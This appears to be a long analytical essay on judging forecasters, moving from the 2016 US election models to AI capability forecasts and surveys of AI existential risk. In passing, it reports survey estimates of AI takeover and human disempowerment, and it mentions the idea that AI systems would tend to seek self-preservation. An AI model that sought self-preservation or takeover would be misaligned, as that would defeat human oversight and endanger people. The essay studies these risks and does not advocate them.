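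Scoring every state does not solve the shortage of elections, because the states' results can be linked. Novak warned that his count of wrong states assumed that the states were independent. If Princeton had missed many more states, Wang could have replied that the polls all erred together, so the misses amounted to one mistake. FiveThirtyEight could have used the same excuse if it had got every state right, which its probabilities made unlikely. Novak had expected links between the states only to increase the number of misses, but they can also reduce it. If a single hidden cause decides a hundred contests, a forecaster who judges that cause correctly gets all hundred right with no more skill than it takes to call one.

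The political scientists Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, put this into a formula. Suppose that a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, and that the correctness of any two calls in the same election has a correlation of ρ. If σ² is the variance of a single call, then

variance of the measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

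This is the formula for averaging polls, with states in place of polls and an added division by the number of elections. Adding states shrinks only the first part. If ρ were 0.2, fifty states would carry as much information as about five independent ones, and using counties or precincts instead would add little because errors in neighbouring places are even more strongly correlated.

Comparing forecasters by their track records is harder than the formula suggests, because most states are easy to call and so provide little evidence of who is better. A forecaster can also have the better average score across the states and still do worse on the presidency, which depends on a few large, close states.

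### Turning scores into weights

Bayesian model averaging extends the Bayes factor to any number of models. It gives each model a starting weight, multiplies that weight by the probability the model gave to the outcome, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If each of the five 2016 forecasts starts at 20%, their final weights are as follows.

| Forecaster | Chance given to Trump | Weight after Trump's win | Weight if Clinton had won |
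|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 53% | 16% |
| New York Times Upshot | 15% | 27% | 19% |
| Daily Kos | 8% | 15% | 21% |
| HuffPost | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 1% | 2% | 22% |

If the same election were rerun, the new weights would raise the average chance for Trump from 11% to 21%. If Clinton had won, reweighting would have lowered it only to 10%.

The method treats the weights as probabilities that each model is the true one, so with enough data it puts nearly all the weight on a single model, even if every model on the list is wrong. It also depends on the starting weights, which are a matter of judgment. Three of the five forecasters gave Trump 8% or less, for much the same reason, so equal starting weights would count that one opinion three times.

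Stacking chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best score on held-out data, meaning outcomes that the modellers did not use to build their models. It doesn't assume that one of the models is true, but it needs many outcomes to work well. If the 2016 result were the only held-out outcome, stacking would put 100% of the weight on FiveThirtyEight, because giving any weight to another forecast would lower the combined probability of Trump's win.

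The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for weighting experts who have no forecasting record. Along with the real questions, the analyst asks test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. The experts answer with ranges, and the analyst scores each expert on how often the true values fall where the ranges imply they should and on how narrow the ranges are. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, except that experts whose ranges miss too often get no weight. The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones.

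### How long it takes to tell forecasters apart

Grimmer and his co-authors asked how many elections it would take to separate a skilled forecaster from a pundit who flips a coin. They made generous assumptions, including that the forecaster's skill never changes and that elections are independent. A forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight did over its four most recent elections, has only a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5) of being ahead of the pundit after one election. That chance doesn't pass 95% until after 24 elections, or 96 years. At 85% accuracy it takes 48 years, and at 55% it takes 2,236.

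It takes far longer to tell two good forecasters apart than to tell a good one from a bad one. Suppose the favourite's true chance is always 89% and one forecaster knows it. That forecaster would need 28 years to score reliably better than someone who always says 50%, and 2,588 years to score reliably better than someone who always says 85%.

The researchers also simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, including its correlations between states, and scored a hypothetical forecaster who knew that model to be the truth. With state-by-state Brier scores, it took 56 years of elections to distinguish this forecaster from one who repeated FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast, and 84 years to distinguish them from one who repeated The Economist's 2020 forecast. With the absolute error in the electoral vote, the gap with The Economist was still unclear after 4,000 years.

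Rankings from real elections have been as unstable as these results suggest. In 2016 and 2020, the poll-based forecasts missed the two-party vote by 1.2 points on average, while the average of the forecasts based on fundamentals missed by 0.3. Grimmer and colleagues report that the two approaches had almost the same average error over the four elections from 2008 to 2020, 0.9 and 1.0 points.

Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, accepted much of this. He helps produce The Economist's forecast, and he wrote that nobody will ever have the data to choose among reasonable forecasts on accuracy alone. But he thought "decades to millennia" was an overstatement, because the three researchers had compared forecasters with the coin-flipper only on who won. Forecasters also predict the margin. Someone who predicted a landslide in 1984 showed more skill than a coin-flipper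 who happened to name the same winner, and a win-or-lose score doesn't capture that difference.

Others whom Gelman consulted suggested tougher tests than comparison with a coin. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight proposed comparing forecasters with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, plus some noise. The economist Rajiv Sethi described a test in which an imaginary trader bets on a prediction market according to a model's probabilities, and the trader's profit measures the model's accuracy. The three researchers replied that one can learn something about politics from a stable relationship between the economy and the vote, but that it is a leap from there to trusting the probabilities.

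Gelman makes a sound case for using margins, and Wang's formula shows how much they add. The Meta-Margin missed by about 2.9 points in 2016. A miss of that size is about 13.5 times as probable under a curve with σ = 4, which can stand in for FiveThirtyEight, as under Wang's curve with σ = 0.5. If Wang's σ was 0.8, the factor is about 4. Both factors fall within Novak's range.

The margins in earlier elections, however, favour Wang's narrow curve. His average miss over the previous six was 0.6 points, and a miss of that size is 3.7 times as probable under his curve as under the wide one. Six misses of that size would favour his curve by around 2,600 to 1, or by several hundred to 1 if the misses were uneven. The 2016 miss shifted the odds back by far less, so a reader who set weights strictly by past margins would have trusted the narrow curve before the election and would still prefer it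 afterwards.

This is too kind to Wang, who already knew how accurate the polls had been in those years when he set the number, so those years were not a fair test of it. Still, it shows a danger in weighting by track record, because a record from a calm period favours whoever assumes the calm will last.

The evidence from 2016 is consistent with the long waiting times. Gelman thinks data can rule out forecasts such as a 99% chance for Clinton, because one upset is enough to discredit them. But a lifetime of data is not enough to rank forecasters who all leave reasonable room for surprise.

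### How the 2022 forecasts about AI turned out

AI forecasters now have a record of their own. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some of them experts on particular dangers and others superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions. They estimated the chance of catastrophes and also answered many questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

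Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

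Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
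| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives each outcome's Bayes factor in favour of the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the factors would multiply to about 65 to 1, and a reader who started with equal weights would put 98% on the experts. But the outcomes are not independent, just as the 2016 results in Michigan and Wisconsin were not. Somebody who expected slow progress in language models would have been wrong on all four for the same reason. If the four count as one piece of evidence, the factor is about 3 to 1 and the experts' weight is about 75%.

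The experts' greater optimism made their forecasts of climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts also expected more from AI than the superforecasters did, but there they were closer to the truth, which helps explain why the two groups' overall scores were so even.

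The weights therefore depend on which questions a reader counts. All 38 questions give the two groups about equal weight, while the four AI questions alone favour the experts by between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1. Since the experts also gave higher estimates of AI risk, counting only the AI questions raises the combined estimate. Wang and Silver disagreed in the same way about which past elections resembled 2016.

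No choice of weights would have repaired the Olympiad forecast. An average of 2.3% and 8.6% lies somewhere between them, and the event happened.

Combining the participants' forecasts helped more than choosing among participants. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, a gain more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the median beat the rule predicting no change, but it did not beat the rule extending the trend.

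### Scores from 2026

Newer results come from a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people what AI would achieve in 2025. Most of them expected fast progress. Half thought that machines would outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

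| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
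| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than those in the 2022 tournament, although they were looking only a year ahead. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 76% to 87% of the time on four of the five benchmarks, 70% of the time on Cybench, and only 58% of the time for revenue. Respondents were roughly calibrated on test scores, for which they had trends to extend, but overconfident about revenue.

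Forecasters at the AI Futures Project made the opposite error. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself during 2027. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, or at 75% or 84% if the predictions are averaged individually instead of grouped by type. The forecasters were grading themselves, but they reported several misses and said that their expected dates had moved later during 2025.

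Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel have kept guessing too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out under the post that 33% was five problems out of fifteen, so the jump was smaller than it looked.

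A larger surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025 the same panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize each, of which mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median estimate was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030 that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve it. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

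The 10% was a poor forecast of AI's ability, but it is harder to score as an answer to the panel's exact question. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and some experts who gave low probabilities had relied on that delay. Judged on ability alone, the result favours the quarter of experts who gave at least 50% by 2030 over the quarter who gave 10% or less, by a factor of 5 or more. This is useful information, but again it comes from one event, and it concerns how fast AI improves rather than how dangerous it is.

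### Whether short-run accuracy bears on long-run risk

Weighting AI risk estimates by past accuracy would be useful if the people who had forecast well so far held different views about the long run from other forecasters. The tournament's organisers found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of each long-term risk, and none was statistically significant.

A weighted average differs from the plain average by the covariance between the weights and the estimates, divided by the average weight. If people's accuracy is unrelated to their estimates, that covariance is about zero, so weighting by accuracy barely changes the answer. It also makes the result noisier, because the average depends more heavily on fewer people. The weighting by group described above can still change the answer, because it compares all the experts with all the superforecasters on a handful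 of AI questions.

Skill may still matter despite a correlation near zero, because thirty-eight questions, many of them on matters far from AI, measure a person's skill only roughly, and this pulls any correlation towards zero. But the newer survey also found no clear link between skill and AI forecasts. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored an average of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected them later scored +0.059, where higher is better. A gap this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

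This result is to be expected, because a test separates two views only if they give different probabilities to its outcome. Epoch AI cites two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose expected dates for advanced AI are decades apart. Much of their disagreement is about how well a high benchmark score translates into the ability to do real work. They could agree on next year's scores, in which case the scores wouldn't show who is right. Benchmark scores are even less useful for judging estimates of risk, since two people can expect the same machines on the same date and disagree about whether anyone will be able to control them.

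Some of the tournament's remaining questions are better suited to telling the groups apart, and the next batch is due to resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the Bayes factor will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

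## How far apart surveys of AI risk are, and why

Past accuracy gives little help in choosing among estimates of AI risk. In 2026 surveys, the median answer ranges from 2% to about 50%. Some of that gap is real disagreement about AI, and some comes from comparing answers to different questions.

### The newest figures

The most detailed figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the panel whose experts guessed too low on mathematics. In its ninth wave of questions, answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, in which AI directly kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

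In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment is before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause, although several respondents explained theirs in terms of AI.

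The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave higher estimates still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event and a median answer in the 40% to 60% bracket. The researchers adapted their question from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

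The latest published results of the AI Impacts survey are three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues took part in October 2023. The 1,321 who received this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, but her *FAQ* defending its methods still described those results as coming soon.

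*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Developers train these models on much of the same text, so the models' errors are probably correlated, and the 241 answers may be worth only a handful of independent opinions.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
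|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, after slow progress | 2% | |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 10% | |
| 59 summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience | Published March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 40–60% | 50.5% |
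| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | 16.2% |

People also quote several other surveys from 2026 alongside these, but their headline results are not probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A person could hold that view about policy whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

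The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, published in September, found that 61% of the national security practitioners it surveyed thought the chance of AI causing a catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for pursuing American leadership in AI. Each respondent applied their own limit, so the 61% may include people who would give very different probabilities.

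A team at University College London surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and published its paper in March 2026. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam gave the team's answer as "our survey suggests not". This is compatible with the AI Impacts median, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation or lost jobs, as Grace thinks many do. Grace also points out that only 4% of those contacted answered the London survey, against 15% for AI Impacts, and that the London team excluded about 20% of the completed answers. Grace runs the AI Impacts survey and so has a stake in the comparison, but a 4% response rate does leave a lot of room for bias.

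Finally, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about a list of AI risks in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. According to Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the experts saw AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. MIT Sloan reports that they judged each risk under two scenarios and placed the catastrophic ones far above the usual thresholds for tolerable risk.

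### Different events and different dates

LEAP's ninth wave shows how much the choice of event matters, because the same people answered several questions within a few weeks. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by the same year, the median expert gave 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The experts' median estimate for the smaller disaster was therefore 12 to 62 times their estimate for the larger one, yet a newspaper could fairly describe any of these figures as experts' estimate of the risk from AI.

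Mass death, extinction and disempowerment are not neatly nested either. A war could kill a tenth of humanity without threatening the survival of the rest, and people could lose control of their future without anybody dying. One respondent at the February summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The median of 25% includes both respondents' answers.

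An AI safety researcher who commented on the summit's results put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, so a table could list the same researcher at 35% or 9%, depending on whether it reported takeover or extinction.

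Differing time frames make estimates just as hard to compare. A note in Klainerman's (2026) essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* lists three personal estimates of the chance of human extinction that AI researchers gave in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

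If the risk is a constant h per year, the chance over n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. Hubinger's 10% in a decade then implies a yearly risk of about 1%, and Williams's 70% in three years implies about 33%. The yearly risks are therefore about thirty times apart, although the original figures differ by a factor of seven. Part of this gap comes from Williams's condition, since Hubinger's figure presumably allows for some chance that governments act. Irving's estimate can't be converted to a yearly risk because nobody knows how many years it covers.

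### The assumed pace of AI

In LEAP's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave the following probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe.

| By | After slow progress | After rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
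| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both attributed the difference to faster progress leaving governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid world, and roughly 30% in the slow world.

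To get a single figure from this table, a reader needs the probability of each scenario. If w is the chance of rapid progress and we ignore any pace in between, the overall risk by 2100 is 2% + 8% × w, which is 3.6% if w is 20% and 8.4% if w is 80%. Two people who agree with the median expert about both scenarios can therefore have overall estimates that differ by a factor of more than two because they expect AI to develop at different speeds. AI systems can already prove famous conjectures, so in mathematics they have gone beyond being capable assistants, and the rapid scenario probably deserves more weight now than it did when the panel answered.

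However, the expected pace of AI progress cannot explain the whole gap between LEAP and the February summit. Somebody who is certain of rapid progress and otherwise agrees with the median LEAP expert would still put the risk at 10%, well short of 25%. Among the summit's respondents, the correlation between the expected date of human-level AI and the estimated risk was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in their risk estimates.

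### A panel question that readers misread

In LEAP's first report, experts estimated what share of their panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembles each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to hold that vote because whether progress counts as "rapid" is a matter of judgment. The average expert's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute presented this as a plain probability, so it seemed to supply a value for w, but it is the share of the panel expected to choose that scenario.

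If every expert answers that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030, the answers alone don't show how likely they think a rapid world is. The experts may all be sure that 23% will choose "rapid" and the rest something else, in which case none of them sees any chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. Or they may all see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none of it will, in which case 23% is their probability of a rapid world.

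The writer titotal, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, helped expose the error and published a full account of it. The Forecasting Research Institute then rewrote the passage without changing the numbers. In the corrected version, reproduced under its *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. People found this mistake without having to wait until 2030, whereas the 2016 forecasters learned only when the votes came in that their assumed polling error was too small.

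### What the wording does

Ezra Karger and colleagues found the most extreme effect of wording in an experiment on members of the public, published in 2023. They gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

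If the same effect applies to AI researchers, the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey may mean very little. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. People who have a tiny probability in mind and feel they must enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which cannot be attempts to express a tiny probability. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of respondents who had not.

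These are good arguments against the idea that the researchers were merely rounding up, but weaker ones against the idea that each format suggests a scale. Someone who has just read about lightning looks for a number on a similar scale to the probability of a lightning strike, while someone faced with a percentage box looks for a number between 0 and 100. Both formats influence the answers, and as Grace says, nobody has shown that the unusual one gives more reliable answers. The experiment does show that many members of the public had no settled probability in mind before they were asked.

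AI researchers' estimates depend on how the question is worded. Grace's team wrote three versions of its extinction question and randomly assigned one to each respondent. The first asked about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, and the second added "within the next 100 years". Both had a median of 5%. The third asked about the same outcome, but only if it was caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That event is narrower than the one in the first version, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median was 10%. No individual respondent was inconsistent, but the group's answers cannot all be right. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

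The same researchers were far less consistent about dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median dates for machines that outdo people at every task and for the full automation of labour were more than 69 years apart.

The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome has also been oddly stable, at 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, the researchers' median date for machines that can do every task became 13 years earlier, moving from 2060 to 2047. If faster progress makes AI as much more dangerous as LEAP's experts think, the risk figure should have risen somewhat. Perhaps many respondents use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", which would make the number a poor way to tell a 2% risk from an 8% one.

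Estimates can also seem to disagree because they summarize the same answers differently. The same 1,321 answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures, so people can quote whichever figure suits their argument.

### Who answers

Most of the people at the February summit had already decided to devote their careers to existential risk, so their median was bound to be higher than that of AI researchers in general. A critic who commented on the results argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared an outlook, then given them essays that promoted it, and that the group represented maybe 30% of current thinking about AI safety. An organiser replied that the attendees had chosen many of the prominent essays by vote, and that many had probably answered before reading them. This doesn't address the criticism of the invitations.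 People who have spent years reading and talking to one another are likely to share mistakes, so the 59 attendees' estimates are not independent, just as election results in the fifty states are not.

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the tenfold gap between its median estimate and that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other possible reasons. The organisers had added "unimpeded" in brackets to the question, and respondents picked a range instead of typing a number. The audience also answered more than two years after the researchers, and AI had advanced in that time.

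The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, has a broad panel, and critics have questioned who in it replies. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell said she had ignored her invitation and guessed that those who accept tend to be junior or keen to have their voices heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents do a careful risk analysis.

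Grace has tested for the first problem more thoroughly than most survey researchers do. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so few recipients could have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few sceptics could have quit at the extinction questions. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had given the subject little or no thought still gave a median estimate of 5%.

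Together, these findings make it unlikely that committed worriers produced the 5%. They don't answer Dietterich's objection, though, and may even support it. If people who have barely thought about a question give the same median as everyone else, then either careful thought happens to lead to the same median or few respondents have thought carefully. In a separate survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. That could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

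Pollsters who reach too many college graduates can correct for it using census data. Grace compared respondents with non-respondents and found, for example, that women replied at about two thirds of the average rate. But no census records how many AI researchers worry about extinction, and there is no agreement on whether the right population to survey is everyone who publishes on AI, those who study its dangers, or people with a good forecasting record.

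### Doubt within each person and disagreement between people

A panel's overall uncertainty has two parts. Each member is unsure, and the members also disagree with one another. For a yes-or-no event the two parts add up exactly. Write p for one person's probability and m for the average of everybody's probabilities. Then

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the total uncertainty of someone who adopts the view of a randomly chosen member. The first term on the right is the members' individual uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement among them.

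The mean answer at the February summit was 0.341, so the total variance is 0.341 × 0.659, or 0.225. The standard deviation of the answers was 0.242, which gives a variance of 0.059. Disagreement therefore makes up about 26% of the total and individual doubt about 74%. The five 2016 forecasts gave Trump an average chance of 11%, for a total variance of 0.098. The variance between them was 0.011, so disagreement made up only 11% of the total.

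If the summit's attendees had discussed the matter until they all agreed on 34%, about three quarters of the uncertainty would have remained. But this measure is based on variance, which barely changes when a probability moves from one in a million to one in a thousand. Disagreement looks much larger when measured by ratios. In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters all estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile of their answers was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. The ratio between them is nearly 400,000, and none of it comes from different events, dates or question formats.

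One person's uncertainty about a date can be much wider than the spread of different people's median dates. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of superintelligence, with a 10% chance that it comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later. The 59 summit attendees' median dates for human-level AI all fell between 2027 and 2045. One reader cited Kokotajlo's range as a sign that the summit had understated the spread of opinion. Another pointed out that the two ranges aren't comparable, because his describes one person's beliefs and the summit's describes many people's medians.

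### How far the election comparison goes

The poll-based forecasters of 2016 had the same data and the same best guess, 323 electoral votes for Clinton, but they disagreed about how wrong that guess could be. If AI forecasters also disagreed only about the size of the error, their probabilities would all be on the same side of 50%, because assuming a larger error moves a probability towards 50% but never past it.

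LEAP's median figures fit that pattern, since even 10% is well below 50%. The summit's answers do not, because a quarter of the attendees gave 50% or more, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more, so some of them expect the outcome that others think unlikely. LEAP's experts are similarly split over AI's abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that one quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. A larger margin of error cannot reconcile views like these, because they are centred on different probabilities.

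The 2016 forecasters also measured Clinton's lead in the same unit, percentage points, so anyone could combine Wang's estimate of her lead with FiveThirtyEight's assumed error and see how the forecast changed. A bare 5% estimate of AI risk can't be broken down this way, because it may come from someone who expects rapid progress and good control or from someone who expects slow progress and poor control. LEAP's two scenarios separate out one of these assumptions, and panels would need to do the same for others before a reader could trace a disagreement to its source.

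Election polls also survey the people who decide the outcome. A perfect poll of everyone who was going to vote, taken on the last day, would have been a nearly perfect forecast. AI researchers do not decide by majority whether AI is dangerous, so a perfect survey of them would only show what they believe.

Some of the estimates also depend on how people respond to the risk. Williams's 70% applies only if governments and companies do nothing, and some LEAP forecasters gave low figures because they expected an early disaster to lead to protective rules. If a high estimate helps cause a slowdown and no catastrophe follows, the forecaster will score badly under any ordinary scoring rule, even if the warning was correct.

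## What structured discussion does to disagreement

Most of the surveys described so far took only one answer from each person, so a respondent who had misread the question, or had never heard the best argument against their own view, had no reason to change their answer. In an elicitation, researchers put the same questions to a group more than once, collect written reasons, and show each member what the others think. Since 2022, several teams have done this for AI risk. In the longest exercises, people argued for months but their estimates hardly moved.

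### What elicitation adds to a survey

The standard procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator then removes the names, summarises the answers and the arguments for higher and lower values, and sends the summary to everybody. The experts answer again, sometimes for several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can more easily change their minds without embarrassment and are less likely to defer to the most senior person on the panel. The written reasons show when two people gave different numbers only because they understood the question differently.

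*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how much work structured discussion can take. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help criminals at each stage of an attack. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of Delphi that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out for AI risk in general. Under IDEA, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, then how likely the range is to contain the truth. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people who start with a best guess tend to set too narrow a range around it. A single ransomware model had ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. The process took weeks or months.

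Accurate long-range forecasts are hard to reward, because an ordinary scoring rule cannot score a forecast about 2100 until 2100. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), a paper by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, recommends reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicts other people's forecasts and earns more for coming closer. If those people are skilled and trying to be right, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right answer.

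Scoring forecasters by how close they are to the group's median fails when the group shares a mistake, because a forecaster who notices the mistake scores worse than one who repeats it. The median of the five 2016 models was an 8% chance of a Trump win. If the modellers had been paid for closeness to that median, FiveThirtyEight would have earned the least for its 29% forecast.

### The 2022 tournament

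The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. They answered 59 questions, many for several dates. They first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. In the third stage the organisers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and in the fourth each merged team read another team's summary of the arguments. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive written reasons and used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions.

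| Median estimate for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe | 2% | 12% | 6 |
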